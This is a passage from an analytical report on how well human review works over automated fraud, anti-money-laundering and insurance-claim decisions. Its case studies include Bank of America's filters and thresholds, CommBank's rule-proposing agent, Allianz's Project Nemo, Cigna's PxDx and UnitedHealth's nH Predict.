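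The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything she needs to do, according to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*. The bank must also cover any interest or charges that the delay directly causes, such as a late fee on her credit card. It does not have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment, so customers bear those losses even when the hold was a mistake.

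Some firms asked the FCA what to do if the four days pass and the bank is still suspicious but has learned nothing new. The FCA replied that a delay does not change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment. The analyst can try to talk the customer out of the payment, which may work better than refusing it, because a customer who trusts the fraudster can pay through another bank. The FCA also encourages the two banks to share information, but respondents said they had no common system for doing so.

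The longer delay covers payments that customers send from their accounts, but not card payments that the payee initiates, which include most purchases in shops.

### Approving rules instead of payments

People can still decide in advance which fast payments the software will stop. CommBank uses an AI agent that looks for new fraud patterns, assesses how serious they are and proposes rules for catching them. The bank's fraud analytics team reviews and approves each rule before the bank uses it. The bank's engineers built the system in three months, and it has helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules.

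Suppose thieves are testing stolen cards with small purchases in a parking app and then buying electronics. The agent proposes declining any electronics purchase over $500 within an hour of a card's first use in that app. On last month's payments, the rule would have stopped 90 purchases, 60 of them fraudulent. An analyst who knows that a festival next weekend will bring thousands of new users to the app may limit the rule to unfamiliar devices. She should also test the rule on days the agent did not use.

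Reviewing rules takes far less time than reviewing payments, but a mistake in a rule can affect many more customers. A rule that wrongly stopped one in 10,000 of CommBank's payments would stop about 2,000 a day. A sensible approval process would therefore give each new rule an expiry date and have someone check a sample of the payments it stopped on its first day. Complaints can also help reviewers find faulty rules. If thirty customers complain about declined train tickets in one morning, a rule is probably wrong, even if each decline looks reasonable on its own.

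CommBank reports that its fraud losses were over 20% lower in the first half of its 2026 financial year (July to December 2025) than in the same months of 2024. The Financial Stability Board gives the same account of an unnamed bank whose details match CommBank's, and credits the agent with helping to reduce the losses. CommBank is more cautious, writing that its "fraud detection technology has played a role", and that technology includes much more than the agent.

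The bank announced the agent in April 2026 but does not say when it went into use, so the agent may have been running for only part of those six months. Fraud was already falling. CommBank (2024) reported a 30% drop in frauds reported by customers, which it attributed to measures such as AI alerts about suspicious transactions. Criminals may also have moved to other banks or other kinds of fraud. A bank can always reduce fraud losses by stopping more payments, so the 20% means little without the number of honest customers whose payments the bank stopped, which CommBank does not give.

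Even if the agent caused the whole fall, we would not know what the human approval contributed. CommBank does not publish how many proposed rules its analysts rejected or changed, so they may have rejected dozens of harmful ones or approved everything.

The bank could test fairly cheaply whether the analysts' review helps by running the rejected rules in shadow mode and comparing them with the approved ones. If the rejected rules would have stopped 25 honest customers for every fraud and the approved ones stop five, the review is useful. If the two groups do equally well, the analysts may be adding only delay. The bank would also need to compare each rule the analysts changed with the agent's original version.

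### When Bank of America stopped investigating

In 2020 Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 US states through prepaid debit cards. If money disappeared from a card, the cardholder could file a notice of error, and federal law required the bank to investigate. Until late September its investigators could compare the transaction's location with the cardholder's home and habits, look at footage from the bank's cash machines, and contact the cardholder. These investigations took place after the loss rather than before payment, and they were how innocent people got their money back.

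Claims surged over the summer of 2020. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, acknowledges that a significant number of criminals were claiming benefits and then falsely reporting theft to get more money. The bank responded with an automated filter that looked for three indicators. From 28 September 2020, if a claim met any one of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred, and its policy was also to freeze the account. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) quotes an internal presentation from that month in which the bank called a detailed review of specific accounts "unmanageable" given the volume. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

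So a person who reported a theft could lose access to any money the thief had left on the card and be unable to receive new benefits on it. Some cardholders went months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. The bank used the filter until 8 June 2021 and rejected about 188,000 notices from people the CFPB says it wrongly turned down. The order does not give the number of false claims the filter stopped, so nobody can calculate its error rate from these figures.

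Investigating each of those 188,000 notices for an hour would have kept about 150 people busy for the 36 weeks the filter was in use. The bank could not have known in advance which claims were honest, so it would have needed more people than that, perhaps several times more. That would have been expensive, but it seems manageable for a bank with $2.5 trillion in assets.

The bank also had an unusually good way to test the filter. When it introduced the filter, it also applied it to old claims and reversed more than 11,000 credits that it had paid to Californians after investigating their claims. In each case, the filter's result contradicted the investigation's. If the bank had carefully reinvestigated a random 400 of these claims before reversing any credits, it would have known, to within about five percentage points, how often the filter was wrong when the two disagreed. Instead it took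 the money back, and until at least December 2021 it corrected these reversals only when the customer asked.

The filter also did not work as the bank intended. From 4 October to 2 December 2020, the accounts it flagged did not freeze. After discovering this, the bank froze most of them on about 17 December. As far as the order shows, the bank did not use the intervening weeks to check whether it should freeze them.

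The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022) fined it another $125 million. In *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, the CFPB estimated that customers would receive hundreds of millions of dollars in redress. The bank had to repay wrongly rejected claims and add a lump sum for the time people had gone without their accounts. Customers with larger losses could submit evidence to an independent administrator. The CFPB also prohibited the bank from rejecting these claims or freezing these accounts solely because of an automated filter, which in effect restored the investigation.

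The OCC ended its order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). A class action continues on behalf of more than 100,000 Californians. A judge ruled on 18 August 2026 that their main claims can go to trial, including the question of whether the bank acted with "malice or oppression" when it introduced the filter, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion* (2026) by Altshuler Berzon, which represents the plaintiffs. The judge has not decided whether the bank did so.

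US Bank had trouble similar to Bank of America's. In December 2023 it agreed to pay $5.7 million in redress and a $15 million penalty over account freezes and other security measures on its unemployment cards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early*.

### Putting a wrongful block right

Any fraud system will sometimes stop honest people, and the harm depends heavily on how soon someone corrects the mistake. A customer who can confirm her identity in ten minutes is only inconvenienced. But many of Bank of America's Californian customers had to verify their identity again through the state's employment department, which had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week. In August 2020, it answered and resolved 1% of them.

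The bank's own phone lines were not much better. From September to December 2020, cardholders across the country waited more than an hour on average to reach the claims team, and they could not file online or in a branch. Until March 2021, Californians could avoid the state's check only if their complaints of hardship reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press, a route that will miss most people who need to appeal.

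In March 2021 the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts. A block also stopped all transactions, but the customer could now verify her identity with the bank and use the card again. This was an improvement, and it did not require a better filter. However, the bank still rejected claims automatically until June, so a customer could regain the use of her card without recovering the stolen money.

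US law gives a bank ten business days to investigate a reported error. The bank can take up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the customer's account, or 90 for some transactions, including debit card purchases in shops. This is a sensible arrangement because the investigator has time to do the job properly and the customer can use the money in the meantime, unless the bank has frozen the account that receives the credit.

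UK payment firms normally have 15 business days to answer a complaint, after which the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. That may be quick enough for a disputed fee, but it is far too slow for a blocked wage payment. Banks therefore need a faster way to release money than their complaints process.

Complaint and ombudsman figures give only a rough minimum for the number of wrongful blocks, and they can fall when service gets worse, because customers who can't reach the bank by phone can't use that route to complain. When a bank checks a random sample of its blocks, it should also measure how long each wrongly blocked customer waited for access to their money. A few very long waits may not show in the average, so the bank should also report how many people waited more than a day.

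Correcting wrongful blocks quickly also changes how much review a bank needs beforehand. If it cuts the cost of a wrongful block from £40 to £10, and the other figures in the earlier example stay the same, blocking becomes cheaper than review once the probability of fraud reaches about 6.5%, instead of 30%. The bank would then block many more honest customers, which is defensible only if nearly all of them can quickly reach someone with the authority to release their money.

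## Human review in anti-money-laundering compliance

Money laundering disguises the proceeds of crime by moving them through accounts and businesses. Banks get much less feedback about it than about fraud, where victims usually notice the missing money and customers whose payments are wrongly blocked can complain. In a laundering case, the customer may be the launderer, and the victims of the original crime rarely know which bank the money went through. A bank may never learn whether a payment it investigated was criminal, and it learns even less about the payments it did not investigate.

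### From alert to report

Suppose a furniture importer in Ohio normally receives a few large payments a month from shops. In March it receives 31 payments, totaling $86,000, from people with no obvious connection to furniture, and sends most of the money abroad within two days. The bank's monitoring software typically checks for such patterns after payments go through. It raises an alert, and an analyst compares the payments with the importer's stated business and any earlier alerts. She can close the alert if she finds an ordinary explanation, such as a new online shop that the importer told the bank about in January.

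If she finds none, an investigator takes over. He looks at a longer period and at related accounts, searches company records and news reports, and may ask the importer for invoices. He then recommends whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), and at many banks a more senior colleague decides.

The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which concerns Bank of America, summarises the duty to report. A bank must report transactions totalling at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve illegal funds or are designed to evade the reporting rules. It must also report transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose, or are out of character for the customer, if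 it knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

A bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one. US supervisors accept that an alert alone may not start the 30-day period, because someone has to review it first, but they expect the review to be prompt. Because the legal test includes "reason to suspect", a bank can break the law by failing to recognise warning signs in its own records.

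Finally, a quality-control team checks a sample of closed alerts and filed reports. It might check whether the analyst looked at all the importer's accounts and whether the amounts in the report match the records. These checks can find a badly handled alert, but not a customer the software never flagged.

The bank is not allowed to tell the importer about the report, so the importer cannot contest it. Such appeals catch some mistakes in fraud and lending decisions. One mistaken report may do a customer no visible harm, but several may lead the bank to close the account.

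### What firms automate, and who answers for it

| Step | What software can do | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Close alerts that resemble ones analysts dismissed | Nobody sees a suspicious case |
| Ranking | Put the most suspicious alerts first | Low-ranked alerts wait for months |
| Gathering evidence | Collect transactions, company records and news | The file omits an account or includes a namesake |
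| Writing the report | Draft the narrative from the investigator's notes | The draft adds or leaves out a fact |

Gathering evidence is probably the safest of these tasks to automate, because copying transactions into a file takes hours and an investigator can check the result. Ranking alerts doesn't close any of them, but a low rank can leave an alert at the bottom of a long queue, which has much the same effect. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) reports that Bank of America had a backlog of 200,000 alerts with no assigned investigator in 2024.

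Automatic closure needs the most care because it removes the person from the review. Crowley and Priamursky describe how one of Bank of America's systems released payments automatically if an analyst had previously judged an alert with the same criteria to be a false positive. An analyst might clear a payment to a trading company after checking who owns it. If the company changes hands a year later, her decision may no longer be right, but the software will keep applying it. A bank can limit the damage by giving each clearance an expiry date and restricting it to the same sender, recipient and purpose.

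A bank is responsible for the reports it files, whether a person or a program wrote them. US banks must name at least one person to run day-to-day compliance, usually called the BSA officer, and FinCEN can penalise individuals as well as institutions. In 2020 Congress told the Treasury to set up simpler processes, including automated ones, for filing noncomplex reports. An automated process would reduce data entry, but the bank would still be responsible for wrong or missing reports.

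Regulators' documentation requirements have varied. The OCC's December 2024 order required Bank of America to record the outcome of each alert and the key facts behind each decision not to file a suspicious activity report. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies issued guidance stating that no general rule requires banks to document a decision not to file. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering* places FinCEN's guidance from that autumn among the agency's efforts to reduce "compliance friction". A bank that wants to automate closures should probably still record a short reason for each one. Otherwise it will train its software on thousands of closed alerts without knowing which ones an analyst examined carefully.

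### Are over 90% of alerts false?

Suppliers of monitoring software often claim that over 90% of alerts are false positives, usually without giving any counts. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 financial institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, does give counts. In 2017 these institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about four reports for every 100 alerts. This ratio does not establish that the other 96 alerts were false positives.

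That conclusion does not follow, because one report can draw on several alerts and some reports begin without any alert, for example after a tip from a branch employee. Suppose a quarter of the 640,000 reports began without an alert and the rest drew on three alerts each. Then 1.44 million alerts, or 9% rather than 4%, contributed to a report. The usual claim would still barely hold, but only if "false" means that the alert did not contribute to a report. The survey is also almost a decade old, and its sponsor wants lighter reporting rules.

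Because money laundering is rare, even a good system will raise many alerts about honest customers. But an investigator's decision not to file a report is only weak evidence that a customer is innocent. The investigator sees mainly what passed through their own bank, and a launderer who spreads money over five banks may look ordinary at each. A false invoice can make a suspicious payment look legitimate. The investigator may also miss something in a hurry, or not file because the amount is under $5,000.

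A suspicious activity report (SAR) does not prove guilt. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* notes that the billions of dollars in the Bank of America case were suspicious but not proven to be criminal. Banks also get little outside confirmation of their suspicions. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, institutions that kept track reported that a median of 4% of their SARs led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Investigators may use a report without contacting the bank, so the rest were not necessarily useless.

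All this makes it hard to train a model. If a bank labels reported alerts as bad and closed alerts as good, its model learns to predict what investigators do. Suppose they routinely close alerts about restaurants because restaurants handle a lot of cash. The model will give restaurants low scores, fewer of their cases will reach an investigator, and the bank will be even less likely to discover any restaurants that were laundering money. This is the selective labels problem again, except that waiting longer seldom reveals who was laundering money.

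### Bank of America's 20-point threshold

On 13 October 2026, FinCEN fined Bank of America $1.2 billion and the OCC fined it $750 million. FinCEN credited the OCC's penalty against its own, so the two fines together came to $1.2 billion. A separate $11.6 million sanctions settlement brought the total to what the U.S. Treasury described as more than $1.21 billion.

The bank admitted willful violations between January 2018 and July 2025, though in this kind of civil case "willful" can mean reckless disregard or deliberately avoiding the facts. It had neither admitted nor denied the findings in the OCC's 2024 order, which had already criticised its alert thresholds and the number of staff investigating cases.

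Crowley and Priamursky describe systems that followed fixed rules, and consider it unclear whether the bank used AI at all. The case is still the most useful public example of how a threshold can make human review ineffective.

According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), the bank's monitoring system, Event Processor, gave points to each alert and grouped alerts by customer. It generally opened a case for investigators only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months, a threshold the bank had originally set by "stakeholder judgment". Internal tests repeatedly showed that certain high-risk factors earned only one point. A customer with only one-point alerts could therefore have 19 in 13 months without triggering a case.

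The bank also examined groups of alerts that scored just below the 20-point threshold, and between 38% and 45% of them led to a SAR. With a sensible threshold, few of the groups just below it would do so. These percentages are for groups of alerts, so they cannot be compared directly with the 4% in the Bank Policy Institute's survey.

The bank nevertheless recalibrated the system in 2021, which reduced the risk points overall. It called the purpose "case load reduction" and treated some loss of SARs as permissible. In 2023 its head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps, and the result of the second test was that the system was working as intended. A bank can have good reasons to repeat a test, such as faulty data, but it should write them down before it sees the second result.

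The bank did not lower the threshold until December 2023. It then reviewed past activity and found that it had failed to file nearly 8,900 SARs, covering almost $4 billion. Its brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, used the same system. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* reports that Merrill knew the threshold was creating blind spots but did not lower it for more than three years.

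The bank projected that lowering the threshold would add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more employees, according to ua.news' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations*. That would have roughly doubled the number of investigations and given each new employee about 21 a month, or one each working day. At the yields found just below the old threshold, each additional report would have taken about two and a half working days of an employee's time. That time would presumably have risen at lower scores. FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs.

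A bank's duty to file SARs stays the same when it has too few investigators. Limiting the number of investigations has some merit, as it does for fraud alerts when analysts are short of time, and many poor reports may not help the police. But a bank often bears its own fraud losses, whereas the people harmed by undetected laundering have no say in how many investigators it hires. If the bank thought these reports were worthless, it should have argued for changing the rules rather than quietly choosing how many to miss.

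### Cases that reviewers never saw

More skilled investigators could not have solved the problem, because they could not review cases that never reached them. Suppose 30% of suspicious activity never reaches an investigator, and investigators recognise 80% of what they see. The bank then detects 56% of all suspicious activity. Training investigators to recognise 90% raises this to 63%, but sending them half of the missing cases raises it to 68%, even if they still recognise only 80%.

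The 30% figure is plausible. Crowley and Priamursky report that between 2019 and 2023, 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity that Bank of America's system captured was never escalated for investigation. Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), from the same law firm, instead describes these percentages as potentially suspicious activity for which the bank filed no suspicious activity report, partly because it lacked investigators. Because the two descriptions differ, the range is safer to treat as a sign of a large failure than as the scoring system's exact miss rate.

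The system gave only limited coverage to some kinds of deposit, so a lower threshold would not have fixed everything. Legal 500 describes two online car-auction customers that received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. FinCEN identified about 220,000 suspicious groups among them, worth over $660 million. Many of the groups contained money orders for round amounts, with consecutive serial numbers, that added up to just under $3,000, the level at which identification rules apply. An investigator would probably have recognised the pattern, but the bank did not distinguish money orders from other deposits of this type.

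The bank also relied heavily on outsiders to identify cases to investigate. For several years, law enforcement inquiries, subpoenas and other external events prompted more than a third of its investigations. A bank can easily track this share, and a high share suggests that its own monitoring is missing a lot. A bank that monitors well may still receive many subpoenas, so the figure is not conclusive, but the bank can check whether its own system had already flagged the same customers.

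Compliance staff did recognise some of the risk. In 2022 they recommended closing the accounts of one of the car-auction customers after more than 100 anti-money-laundering cases. The team that managed the relationship objected that the customer was "a large and valued client", and in March 2023 the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. FinCEN accepted that closer monitoring or restrictions on particular products may be enough without closing an account. But the relationship team had an obvious interest in keeping the client, which is why reviewers need someone independent to settle such disputes.

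The 2024 order required the bank to test its thresholds regularly, document how it set them, and use manual checks for activity outside its automated systems. More than a year later, the bank was still failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity, according to newsroomamerica.com's *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026). The OCC also found that the BSA officer and staff lacked sufficient expertise and that internal auditors had missed long-standing problems, so the bank could not have relied on hiring alone.

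### Sampling below the threshold

A bank can estimate how many suspicious customers it is missing by investigating a random sample of those who scored too low to raise an alert. Suppose 200,000 customers fell below the threshold last quarter. The bank picks 500 at random, and its investigators find that three should have led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). That is 0.6% of the sample, which suggests about 1,200 missed customers among the 200,000.

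The estimate is rough because it rests on only three cases. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a range from a small count, gives a 95% range of roughly 400 to 3,500 missed cases. A more cautious method lowers the bottom of the range to about 250. If the bank filed 4,000 SARs from alerts in the same quarter, the Wilson range means it caught between 53% and 91% of reportable cases. A sample four times as large with the same rate, 12 cases in 2,000, would narrow the range to between about 700 and 2,100 missed cases.

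Even if none of the 500 were reportable, the bank could still have missed up to about 1,200 cases.

The investigators should not know which cases came from the sample. If they know that the software gave a customer a low score, they may look less carefully, and the bank would then underestimate how many reportable cases it misses. If investigators wrongly treat just one innocent customer in 200 as reportable, they will produce two or three apparent misses in a sample of 500, so a second investigator should independently check every case the first one considers reportable.

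The bank could instead draw more of the sample from customers just under the threshold, where it expects to find more reportable cases. It might take 250 from the 10,000 nearest customers and 250 from the other 190,000. If it finds ten reportable cases in the first group, it can estimate that it missed about 400 in that group, and it has a strong case for lowering the threshold. But if it finds none in the second group, that group could still contain over 2,000. Bank of America's tests just below 20 points were good evidence of a bad threshold, but such tests provide little evidence about customers with hardly any points, such as those whose money orders the system barely examined.

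Two people who each investigate one case per working day would finish a sample of 500 in about a year. Most low-scoring cases should take less than a day, and a large bank can surely afford the work. For most of the period, Bank of America had no objective limit on how many suspicious cases it was prepared to miss. A sample is much more useful if the bank has such a limit and has decided in advance what it will do if the result exceeds it.

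### Does AI reduce the work?

Google Cloud launched an AI product for detecting money laundering in 2023. It reported that HSBC, compared with its previous monitoring, had found two to four times as many suspicious cases while cutting alerts by more than 60%.

Finding more suspicious activity with fewer alerts is more impressive than only reducing alerts, which any bank can do by raising a threshold. Suppose the old system raised 100,000 alerts, of which 4,000 proved suspicious. The new one would raise 40,000, of which 8,000 to 16,000 proved suspicious, so the suspicious share would rise from 4% to between 20% and 40%.

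But HSBC and its supplier produced the figures, and the bank's own staff presumably decided which cases were suspicious. The announcement included no estimate of missed cases. The new system might find 8,000 cases and still miss 1,500 of the 4,000 that the old one found, perhaps all involving one kind of laundering. HSBC could check this by running both systems over the same months and investigating a random sample of the customers that only the old system flagged. Below-threshold sampling would then help estimate what both systems missed.

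A 60% cut in alerts may save much less than 60% of the work, because the alerts it removes tend to be the easy ones. If 60,000 easy alerts take five minutes each and the remaining 40,000 take 40 minutes each, removing the easy ones saves only about 16% of the hours. If the new system finds more suspicious cases, the bank also has more investigations to do and more reports to write. HSBC might reasonably regard that as a success, but its staffing budget would not fall as much as its alerts.

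McKinsey's October 2026 estimate of a reduction of up to 50% is harder for a bank to use, because 50% is the best case. A bank that staffs for the best case may end up with a backlog, and would then be strongly tempted to move the threshold.

### Language models in alert review

Sanctions screening checks whether a customer or payee is on an official list. Conventional software flags names that are spelled similarly to a listed name. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025), a Federal Reserve working paper by Allen and Hatfield, compared four families of language models with several conventional methods of matching names and addresses. On average, the language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best conventional method and detected 11% more true matches.

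The language models were also more than 10,000 times slower than conventional matching. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried conventional matching for easy cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. This was nearly twice as fast as using the language model for everything, and just as accurate. A bank could add a third step in which a person reviews the cases that the language model is also unsure about.

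The study counted missed matches as well as false alarms, which most workload claims don't do. It could count both because each pair of names in the test had a known answer. Money laundering alerts seldom have a known answer, so the 92% reduction may not carry over from checking a name to judging why 31 strangers paid a furniture importer.

Other researchers have focused on writing suspicious activity reports (SARs). *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which several AI agents plan the work, identify the likely type of crime, gather outside information and check the draft, which a human investigator then reviews and edits. Naik and colleagues report that the system produces SARs faster and more accurately than traditional methods, but warn that language models can invent facts and explain their reasoning poorly.

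Drafting is a reasonable place to start, because the investigator has already looked at the case and can correct the text. A well-written draft can still make weak evidence sound convincing. Suppose the importer's payments came from 31 people and the draft calls them "a network of associates". The investigator may let the phrase stand even though nobody has shown that these people know one another. Linking each factual statement to a transaction or document would make such phrases easier to spot. The investigator should also write down her own grounds for suspicion before she reads the draft.

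Automatic closure is harder to test, but a bank can begin in shadow mode. The software marks the alerts it would close, while analysts handle every alert without seeing the marks. The bank then counts how many marked alerts lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). If 12 out of 10,000 do, the software would have missed about one report for every 830 alerts it closed. The bank should also have experienced investigators re-examine a random sample of the marked alerts that analysts closed, because the software may have learned the analysts' mistakes.

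Banks may hesitate to run such tests because they could expose failures in their current systems. In December 2018, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies tried to reassure them in a joint statement on innovation. If a bank tests an AI system and finds suspicious activity that its existing process missed, the agencies will not automatically assume that the existing process is deficient. This policy is sensible because banks will test less if they expect to be punished for what they find. It gives little reassurance to a bank that finds missed reports and then keeps the same threshold for another three years.

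## Human review in insurance claims

An insurance customer knows when a decision has gone against her, unlike a customer whose bank reports her for suspected money laundering. She can complain or appeal, but in the meantime she may have to pay for the treatment or repair herself, or go without.

When a claim arrives, the insurer checks that the policy was in force, that it covers the event, that the amount is reasonable and that nothing suggests fraud. Insurers commonly let software pay simple claims that pass these checks and send doubtful claims and proposed refusals to a person. That person can ask for photographs or receipts, pay all or part of the claim, or refuse it with reasons.

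Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes a partly automated process for pet insurance claims. A pet owner uploads a vet's invoice, and software reads it and compares details such as the date and policy number with the insurer's records. If the result is uncertain, the claim goes to a person. In 2025 the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims without human involvement.

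### Why refusals need more care than payments

An insurer that wrongly pays an €80 vet's bill loses €80, but a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for medical care may go without it and become seriously ill. The insurer also keeps the money. If it wrongly refuses to pay for $350 blood tests and reverses one in ten of these refusals on appeal, it saves an average of $315 per refusal, before the cost of handling appeals. An insurer that chose its review band using only its own costs would therefore refuse too many claims automatically.

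Wrongful payments do some harm too. False claims raise everyone's premiums, and some medical treatments are useless or dangerous. But an insurer has a financial reason to look for claims it should not have paid. It has less reason to look for claims it wrongly refused, because those refusals appear to save it money.

A rule that software may pay claims but never refuse them has to cover partial payments and delays. If a homeowner claims £900 and the software pays £600, it has refused a third of the claim. Asking her for a fourth document may be much like a refusal if she gives up.

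The Financial Stability Board cites health insurance claim approval as an example of a decision where accuracy may matter more than speed, so a person might sign off on each decision. An insurer with too few staff to do that should probably have them check the refusals first.

The Board also describes an insurer whose system drafts underwriting assessments for staff to review. Underwriters decide whether to insure someone and at what price, and a mistake may go unnoticed until the customer makes a claim years later. If the draft leaves out a heart condition the customer disclosed, the underwriter may charge too little, and a claims handler may later accuse her of hiding it. The underwriter should therefore check the draft against the original application.

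### Allianz's Project Nemo

Allianz introduced Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025, after less than 100 days of work. It handles claims of up to AUD 500 for food that spoils when severe weather cuts off the power. These claims used to take four days or more because they arrived when staff were busy with more serious storm damage.

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven AI agents with separate tasks. A planner starts the work, and a cyber agent oversees data security. Other agents check the customer's coverage, look for a weather event that matches the claim, check for fraud and calculate the payment. An audit agent then summarises the other agents' decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. A claim for AUD 250 of food reaches the employee less than five minutes after the customer submits it.

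This is a sensible first stage for a pilot. The claims are small and similar, outside weather data can confirm part of the customer's account, and the insurer can correct a mistaken refusal by paying later. As with the loan application based on the wrong income, the weak point is that the employee sees a summary, which may look consistent even if the coverage agent has misread the policy.

Having a person approve each payment may also cost about as much as it saves. If 5% of claims for AUD 250 are invalid and the employee catches half of them, her review saves an average of AUD 6.25 per claim, which pays for only a few minutes of her time. Customers benefit more from her review of proposed refusals. Allianz sends potential refusals to experienced claims handlers and trains employees to challenge the system's recommendations.

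The company reports that Nemo cut processing and settlement time by 80%. It later reported that the time fell from about seven days to less than one. Since the agents finish in minutes, most of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for an employee or for the payment to arrive. The company compares the system's outputs with actual claim outcomes, but it has not published an error rate or said how often employees disagree with the agents, so readers can't tell whether the faster process pays the right people.

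Allianz was exploring similar systems for travel delays, simple car insurance claims and property damage. A 2026 trade report, *Canstar salutes Allianz’s ‘smart tech’ for food spoilage claims*, still describes Nemo as a tool for spoiled food. Travel delays would be a fairly small step because flight records can confirm them. Car damage would be a much larger one because somebody has to judge what a repair should cost and perhaps who caused the accident. Allianz has not published the conditions Nemo would have to meet before handling either type of claim.

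### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Internal records from the US health insurer Cigna suggest that its doctors had no time to examine claims carefully. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the combination isn't on Cigna's list of acceptable ones, a company doctor can sign the refusal without opening the patient's file.

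According to the records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending three minutes on each claim would have taken 15,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 44 doctors over the same period. One doctor refused roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would have left her about ten seconds for each even if she had done nothing else.

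Cigna called ProPublica's report "biased and incomplete", according to ProPublica. The company said PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. In its formal reply to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Few people would object to the automatic approvals, so the dispute is about the refusals of claims that don't match. Some of these refusals were probably right, because a plan may not cover a test for a particular diagnosis. Others may have resulted from a clerical error that the patient's doctor could have corrected. A reviewer can't tell these apart in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that the review was nominal, but it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

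Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, alleging that it had promised that medical directors would decide their claims, but that the directors did not review them. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case continue. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, but allowed them to try again. Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs whose cases, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx.

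The ruling did not decide whether Cigna's process was lawful. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

In a dispute over UnitedHealth, another large US insurer, reviewers allegedly had little freedom to disagree with a prediction. The dispute involves Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide publicly funded health coverage, mainly to people over 65. Gene Lokken, aged 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers.

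His estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a tool built by its subsidiary naviHealth, in place of doctors. The tool compares a patient with similar patients to estimate how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the plaintiffs claim that employees had to follow the tool's rigid criteria or risk losing their jobs.

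HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, an employee could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Such a target would remove the incentive to override the tool, even if employees had the medical knowledge and formal authority to do so.

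UnitedHealth says its medical directors, not AI, make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The 2025 opinion recorded that the company denied any use of nH Predict. By 2026 the company argued more narrowly that it had not used the tool before July 2019 and that the tool did not make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the main allegations.

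In February 2025 the court ruled that federal Medicare law overrides most of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. It let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's own documents said that its clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care. The court had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and it has not decided who is right. Even if the plaintiffs win, the result may depend on the wording of UnitedHealth's documents, and an insurer could avoid a similar claim by leaving such a promise out of its own.

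In the Minnesota court's *Order* (2026), a magistrate judge deferred deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. She ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether it was designed to replace doctors' judgement, how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it, and how the company evaluated the staff who recommended care. She did not require UnitedHealth to disclose the source code. The documents could show far more about the quality of the human review than the company's public statements do.

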